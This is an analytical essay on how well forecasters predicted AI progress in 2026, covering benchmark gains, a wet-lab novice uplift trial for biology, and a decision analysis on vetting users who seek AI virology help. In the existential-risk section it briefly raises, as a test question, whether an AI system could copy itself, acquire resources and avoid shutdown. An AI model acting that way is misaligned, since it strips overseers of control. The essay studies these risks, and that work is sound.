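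On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independent checking programs and confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a weaker one.

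AI clearly gave substantial help in both cases. The Clay Institute waits two years before recognising a solution, but that does not change what AI could do in 2026.

The panel could have been unlucky, but the timing is harder to explain as bad luck. If its 20% were spread evenly over the roughly five years to the end of 2030, the chance in the first year would be about 4%. Mayland, who had said 40%, did better. If the question resolves as "yes", his Brier score for 2030 will be 0.36, compared with 0.64 for a forecast of 20% (lower scores are better).

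Demis Hassabis's remark, which had influenced Mayland most, was about right on timing, as a rival company produced a solution about a year and a half later. But one accurate forecast doesn't make executives reliable forecasters. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

Forecasters outside the panel were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. In July they had expected one in the 2040s. Many of them rarely update their answers, so Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, but still long after 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*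 (2024) is a stricter question, which requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

A surprise this large can also make forecasters overcorrect. Within a week, prediction markets' estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

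Mowshowitz also quotes an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Claude's estimate did not account for the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. A panel of AI models could make the same mistake if an official asked it about a capability a company had already found in private tests.

### Eight months of progress in three weeks

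LEAP's forecasts of time horizons also soon looked too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase the experts had expected for the rest of the year.

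The experts were in effect predicting a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR had measured much faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 11 hours. We may never know how close that forecast was, because METR has since moved to longer tasks.

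### A laboratory trial with the opposite result

Answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial with 153 novices to find out how much language models help with the practical work. The novices had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very few instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Active Site randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and mid-2025 language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

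The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives their forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
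| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts in between. But the virologists' largest mistake was about beginners, not about AI. They expected more than four times as many people to succeed without AI as actually did, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply that it would double. Since AI did not raise the rate at all, the virologists were closer on that measure. (In percentage points, the two groups expected similar gains, 10 and 8.)

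The ranking of the groups is also uncertain because each had so few people. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, though, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time. This one case is not enough evidence to conclude that generalists are better than virologists at judging biological risk.

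The trial was small, with five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians, and narrowly rules out the superforecasters' 8 points, but AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial's researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The forecasters therefore expected too large an effect, but the trial does not rule out that AI helped.

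Parry and colleagues asked the same people about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate before they knew the results was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

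The second panel's 0.3% is surprisingly low given the earlier biorisk survey. The first panel had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and o3 had done so by the time the second panel answered. The second panel consisted of different people, who may have started from a lower estimate, although its slightly wider definition of an outbreak should have raised the figure. Or experts may have seen passing the virology test as a sign of great danger while it seemed far off, and as less of one after a model had passed. If so, officials should be careful with answers of the form "if AI could do this, I would put the risk at that", because people may not know how they will react.

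### How much weight the pattern can bear

Nearly all of the many examples of forecasters guessing too low on tests come from a few companies during the same four years of rapid progress. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about language models in general would have missed the Olympiad medal, the virology test and the Riemann proof, even though they are different achievements. Todd's comparison of forecasters also found that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress, but it covers part of the same period. The evidence that forecasters guess too high on practical effects is a single trial in which nine people succeeded.

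Early results also exaggerate how often forecasts are too late. If people predict that something will happen in 2035 and it happens in 2026, everyone can see at once that the forecast was too late. But if it won't happen until 2050, nobody can tell that the forecast was too early until 2035 has passed. Anyone who counts the mistakes in 2026 will therefore find mostly forecasts that were too late, even if just as many will turn out to be too early.

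The biorisk survey may be partly a case of this. If its participants had correctly given each of the 13 capabilities a 10% chance of arriving within months, and the capabilities were independent, there would still be a 38% chance that two or more arrived. The participants may have been more surprised than these figures imply, but an official who hears only about the two that arrived will judge them too harshly. The tournament's questions about test scores are better evidence, because they had fixed dates and the institute could mark every one.

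The AI 2027 scenario, however, predicted faster progress than happened. Its expectations for AI were much higher than those of most of LEAP's experts, so only some forecasters underestimate AI.

The line between tests and practical effects may also be in the wrong place. The Riemann hypothesis was a problem that mathematicians badly wanted to solve, not a test for AI, so for them the proof is a practical result. But as with most tests, a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". METR's November results fit this, since they were strongest on tasks that a program can mark.

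On this view, an official should ask of each capability whether a computer can tell that an attempt has succeeded. It often can for hacking, because a program either gets into the system or doesn't, but not for a novice trying to keep cells alive in a laboratory. Forecasters would then be more likely to predict too late a date for hacking ability than for laboratory help. This explanation seems more plausible to me than a general gap between tests and practice, but we can't tell from one laboratory trial which is right, because the novices may have failed through lack of manual skill, wrong advice from the models or asking the wrong questions.

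### What would test it

Active Site could repeat its trial with newer models. After seeing the first results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a median success rate with AI of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If current models brought the rate to 25%, the forecasters would have been too high the first time and too low the second, which would look more like slow adjustment to whatever they had last seen. They said that a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

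A second trial of the same size could detect a jump to 25%, but not the rise that forecasters expect. To have an 80% chance of telling an 11% success rate from 7%, the organisers would need about 800 people in each group, ten times as many as in the first trial.

One more trial would add only one more case. A better check would be to ask the same people for two forecasts about the same new model, its score on a test and its effect in a controlled trial, with fixed dates for both. If errors in either direction were equally likely and unrelated, each pair would have a one-in-four chance of being too low on the test score and too high on the effect. At least six of eight pairs would then show this pattern only about once in 240 attempts, so luck would be a poor explanation for such a result. The pairs should come from different fields and years, so that one burst of progress can't account for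 all the results.

LEAP has already collected some forecasts of effects outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts are weak tests of AI's effect because losses had roughly doubled since 2022, and the same growth rate would bring them to about $27 billion in 2026 regardless of AI progress.

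Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on how the question was worded. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already out. Someone who had expected governments to intervene soon was right about what an official would care about, but the order will not count as a correct forecast.

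### Why results by 2030 may not end the argument about catastrophe

Better forecasts of capabilities might do little to settle how dangerous AI is. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for evidence that would bring people worried about AI and sceptics closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people for each group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover.

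Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give the risk more attention, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

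The participants then proposed questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

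Such questions are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both give METR a 50% chance of finding the ability. If METR finds it, they will move to 24% and 0.2%. If not, they will move to 16% and 0%. The gap between them will be either 23.8 or 16 points, which averages 19.9, the same as now. Two people can expect evidence to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

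The two groups disagreed little on many near-term questions. They also gave almost the same chance (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, and few questions that can be answered by 2030 bear on what happens over centuries.

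None of the strong questions was about general progress in AI. The Riemann proof alone would therefore probably not have changed these participants' views much, although Yudkowsky describes it as the warning sign people had named most often in advance. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways or helping to develop lethal technology. The worried group cared more about whether researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An official who funds only one of these kinds of evidence may persuade only one of the groups.

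The 5% figure comes from 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, who forecast how they would react to news. The experts in the biorisk survey also forecast their own reactions, and later estimates did not rise as those forecasts implied. Once METR or a similar group has an answer, the institute could ask the same 22 people again and measure how far the gap has closed.

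## One question answered by each method, and the decision that follows

Suppose the AI Office must decide in early 2027 whether to require AI companies to vet anyone who wants detailed help with laboratory virology. Active Site's trial found that mid-2025 models did not raise the share of novices who completed its three core tasks, but companies have since released much stronger models. Would the newer models greatly raise that share, and should the Office require vetting before anyone knows?

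The stakes depend on what a higher success rate would lead to. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 given each of several hypothetical results of a repeat trial in 2026. The last column below counts such an outbreak as 100,000 deaths.

| Novices who succeed with AI | Chance of outbreak in 2028 | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
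| 5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 400 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1,000 |

The death count is crude because an outbreak could kill millions, or it could meet the forecasters' definition by doing $1 trillion of damage while killing far fewer than 100,000 people. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent, since the panel's overall estimate after the first trial was 0.2%, lower than its estimate even for the mildest result here. But the calculations below use only the differences between rows, which are fairly regular, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 20 expected deaths.

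### Five methods, one trial

Elicitation gives the most direct answer. The forecasters' median was 7% for a 2026 repeat and 11% for a 2030 repeat. Half of the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, so the forecasters' best guesses were close together, but that range doesn't measure how sure each forecaster was. Someone whose best guess is 7% could still think there is a one-in-ten chance that the right figure is 25%.

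The answer from a reference class depends on whether it consists of laboratory work or computer work. Laboratory studies are scarce. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The largest laboratory study is Active Site's own. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, pooled its results across tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.3 times as likely to finish the core sequence. Since 6.6% finished with the internet alone, that implies about 9% with AI.

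Studies of computer work find larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. If the same factor applied in the laboratory, 26% would succeed. Newer models also help more than older ones with some computer work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used a newer model to speed up a program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model.

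The analyst can get an upper limit from the easiest of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% of novices kept human cells alive for as long as the trial required. Unless better advice also raises that figure, no more than 69% can complete all three tasks. This limit is much too loose for the official to dismiss the safeguard, because even 50% would mean 1,000 extra expected deaths.

One trial is not enough to fit a trend in success rates, but there is some evidence that the models' advice is improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the novices' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one of the core tasks, novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them before doing the work by hand. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, 29 used the right pieces and the right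 method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled the novices.

As a rough projection, suppose better advice had given all 60 people the right plan, and they had been as good at the manual work as the 29 were. About 25 would then have succeeded at this task instead of 12. Four of the original 12 completed the whole sequence, and at that rate about eight of the 25 would have done so, or 11% of the group. If all 60 had succeeded at this task, 26% of the group would have completed the sequence at the same rate.

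A scenario planner would describe three futures without assigning probabilities to any of these rates. In the first, a lack of manual skill holds novices back, and success stays near 5%. In the second, novices mainly lacked correct advice, and 25% succeed once they have it. In the third, people also learn to use the models well and build tools around them, and success reaches 50%.

| Method | Success rate with newer models | What it leaves out |
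|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7% in 2026, 11% in 2030 | The chance of a result far from the best guess |
| Reference class: laboratory work | 9% | Progress in AI since mid-2025 |
| Reference class: computer work | 26% | Manual skill |
| Upper limit | At most 69% | How likely a result near the limit is |
| Trend in advice | 11% to 26% | Better advice on the other tasks, and novices who ignore good advice |
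| Scenarios | 5%, 25% or 50% | How likely each future is |

Two of the methods produce 11%, but their agreement is weak confirmation. The forecasters had seen the first trial's results, and the projection uses data from the same trial, so anything odd about that trial would affect both.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Most of the gap between 9% and 26% comes from one assumption about why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better models will change little. If the models misled them, the first trial's results are a poor predictor of the next trial's.

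The notebooks are good evidence that wrong plans mattered, since 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly because those 56 had requested the right pieces, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones.

But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed too. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

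Current models also make poor laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria. Their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had the knowledge they needed, but a novice may not know which hint to give.

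Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, dispute how much protection inexperience offers, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing task gives their argument some support, because 55% of novices completed it using only the internet, more than the trial's organisers had expected.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Active Site could test how much each one matters by adding a third group to the next trial, with a correct written plan and no AI. If few of them finished, lack of manual skill would be the main obstacle, and better advice could not help much. If a quarter finished, the official should expect models that give equally good advice to have a similar effect.

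### Should the safeguard come first?

To decide now, the official needs some figures that nobody has published, and the ones used here are only illustrative. Suppose the repeat trial can have two results, 25% success ("large uplift") or 5%. The safeguard removes all of the 400 extra expected deaths, and its cost, in money and delayed medical research, is as bad as 100 deaths. Write p for the probability of large uplift. The safeguard is worth adopting if

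400 × p > 100

which means that p must be above 25%.

A 25% chance of a 25% success rate and a 75% chance of a 5% rate give an average of 10%, so the official can compare each method's answer with 10%. The methods support different decisions because the forecasters' 7% and the laboratory class's 9% are below 10%, while the forecasters' 11% for 2030 and the lower trend figure are just above it, and the computer class's 26% is far above it.

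An official who trusts the laboratory evidence and puts p at 10% would do without the safeguard, while one who trusts the trend and puts p at 30% would adopt it. The table also shows, in the same units, how much knowing the trial's result before deciding would be worth to each official.

| Chance of large uplift | Expected loss without safeguard | Loss with safeguard | Expected loss if the result is known first | Value of knowing |
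|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 30% | 120 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Information is worth most at the break-even point, where the two choices look equally good. But both officials should want the trial, even though they disagree about the safeguard. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). Even for the official at 10%, a perfectly informative repeat at that price would be worthwhile if preventing a death is worth more than about $63,000.

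They don't have to do nothing while they wait. METR separates developing a safeguard, which takes months, from putting it into use, and recommends that companies start developing before a trial shows the need. Suppose 20 of the 100 pays for development and 80 for use, and the trial reports before 2028, the year the forecasts cover. The loss under each policy, and its largest regret (how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative), would be:

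| Policy | Small uplift | Large uplift | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 400 | 300 |
| Adopt now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Develop now, use only if the trial finds large uplift | 20 | 100 | 20 |

If the only choices were to do nothing or adopt now, adopting would be the better choice under minimax regret. With the third policy available, the best choice under that rule is to develop the safeguard and wait. This policy also has the lowest expected loss for both officials, at 28 for the one whose estimate is 10% and 44 for the one whose estimate is 30%.

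An official who can't choose between 10% and 30% could use the whole range. Doing nothing would then cost between 40 and 120, compared with 100 for adopting now, so either could cost less. If the official judges each policy by its least favourable probability, adopting now is better than doing nothing. But developing and waiting is the best of the three policies at every probability in the range, so the official doesn't need to settle on a single probability.

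This agreement depends on when the trial's results arrive. If they came halfway through 2028, half of the year's extra risk would already have passed, and the loss from waiting would be 300 if uplift were large. The official at 10% would go back to doing nothing (an expected loss of 40, against 48 for waiting), the official at 30% would adopt now (100 against 104), and minimax regret would also favour adopting now. Four people worked on the first trial for more than a year, and although METR expects later ones to be quicker, the AI Office would have to commission the repeat almost immediately to get results in time.

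Waiting also makes sense only if companies can tighten the safeguards later. METR proposes a trial about every six months, but only for releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a company plans to publish a model's files for anyone to download, the official should insist on the trial before the release.

The estimate of 400 deaths may be the least reliable number in the calculation. In the panel's first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If large uplift multiplied each forecaster's estimate by as much as it multiplied the median, it would add about seven expected deaths for someone at 0.005% and about 1,330 for someone at 1%. The forecaster at 0.005% should then reject the safeguard even if large uplift were certain, while the one at 1% should adopt it if the chance of large uplift were above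 7.5%.

The forecasters' answers were closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but no laboratory trial can show whether they converged on the right figure. Some of the extra risk they expect may come from AI systems the safeguard would not cover, in which case the safeguard would prevent fewer than 400 deaths.

### How much evidence each use requires

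Jackson and colleagues argue that the quality of a risk model depends on its use. Several models may be good enough for ranking safeguards if they give the same order, even if their totals are far apart. They suggest using cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk when enforcing a threshold.

The ranking rule works for some choices. Suppose one model predicts that vetting users would prevent 300 deaths and screening DNA orders would prevent 100, while another predicts 30 and 10. The totals differ tenfold, but an official who can afford only one of two equally expensive measures should choose vetting under either model.

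Agreement on the order of the measures is not enough if their costs differ. If vetting costs 100 and screening costs 5, vetting is better under the first model, with a net benefit of 200 compared with 95. Screening is better under the second, because vetting would do more harm than good (−70 compared with +5). Vetting still prevents more deaths under both models, but the official also needs to know roughly how many. Agreement on the order is enough to choose among measures with similar costs, but not to decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

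We can test the advice about thresholds on the first trial. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate extends up to about 13%. If the AI Office had set its limit at 25%, it could have defended a finding that the mid-2025 models were below it, at least for novices in these conditions. If it had instead set the limit at 9%, the break-even point for using an already developed safeguard (80 divided by 20 deaths per percentage point, plus the starting 5%), it could not have cleared the models without a larger trial, because the interval extends above that limit even though the observed rate is below it.

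This kind of upper bound also goes out of date. It applies to those models and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. No experiment lets us calculate a bound on the chance of an outbreak.

### Averaging models without a track record

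The official could combine the methods instead of choosing one. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several risk models and averaging their results, as weather forecasters do with *Bayesian model averaging*. Each weather model gives a probability for every possible outcome. The combined forecast is a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight given to the models that recently did better.

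In its simplest form, the technique multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two models start with equal weights, one gives an 80% chance of rain and the other 40%, and it rains. The first now has two-thirds of the weight. If they give 60% and 30% for the next day, the combined forecast is

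⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 30% = 50%

Forecasters can repeat this every day in many places, so an overconfident model soon gets less weight. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that the method gives well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges than the raw collection of models.

The official has no such history of accuracy to guide the choice of weights, yet that choice determines the decision. With equal weights, the 10% from the laboratory evidence and the 30% from the trend average to 20%, and the official would not adopt the safeguard now. If the trend had more than three-quarters of the weight, the average would exceed 25%, and the official would adopt it.

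A repeat trial would be a first step towards weighting the two estimates. If it found large uplift, the trend-based estimate's weight would rise from 50% to 75%, because that result was three times as likely under it as under the laboratory-based estimate. If it did not, the laboratory-based estimate's weight would rise only to 56%, because that result was 90% likely under it and 70% likely under the trend-based estimate. Neither result would provide weights for the models of outbreak risk. Averaging those models can show officials how far apart they are, but the average doesn't have the proven reliability of weather forecasts.

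### What would settle the choice of rule

Researchers could test the decision rules on old forecasts. They would collect resolved questions about AI capabilities on which forecasters had disagreed. To each question they would apply several rules, such as averaging the forecasts, minimax regret, and judging by the least favourable probability, using only the forecasts made at the time. They would assign a loss of 100 whenever a rule called for a safeguard, and 400 whenever it did not and the capability arrived. The rule with the smallest total loss would be the best supported choice for future decisions.

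The result would depend on the choice of questions. With only these two options and these costs, minimax regret always calls for the safeguard, because the largest regret is 100 with the safeguard and 300 without it. It would therefore beat a rule of never acting whenever more than a quarter of the capabilities arrived. It would look excellent on questions from the past few years, when AI often improved faster than forecasters expected, and wasteful on questions from a period of slow progress. A fair test would need questions from both kinds of period and several cost ratios.

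Even then, the test would not cover catastrophes. Some of the disagreement is also about values. Two officials who accept every number here may still choose differently because one thinks it is worse to leave people unprotected and the other thinks it is worse to restrict people on weak evidence. A legislature can decide how to weigh those two mistakes, and it should do so before the next trial's results come out, because afterwards companies and campaigners will know which rule gives the result they want.
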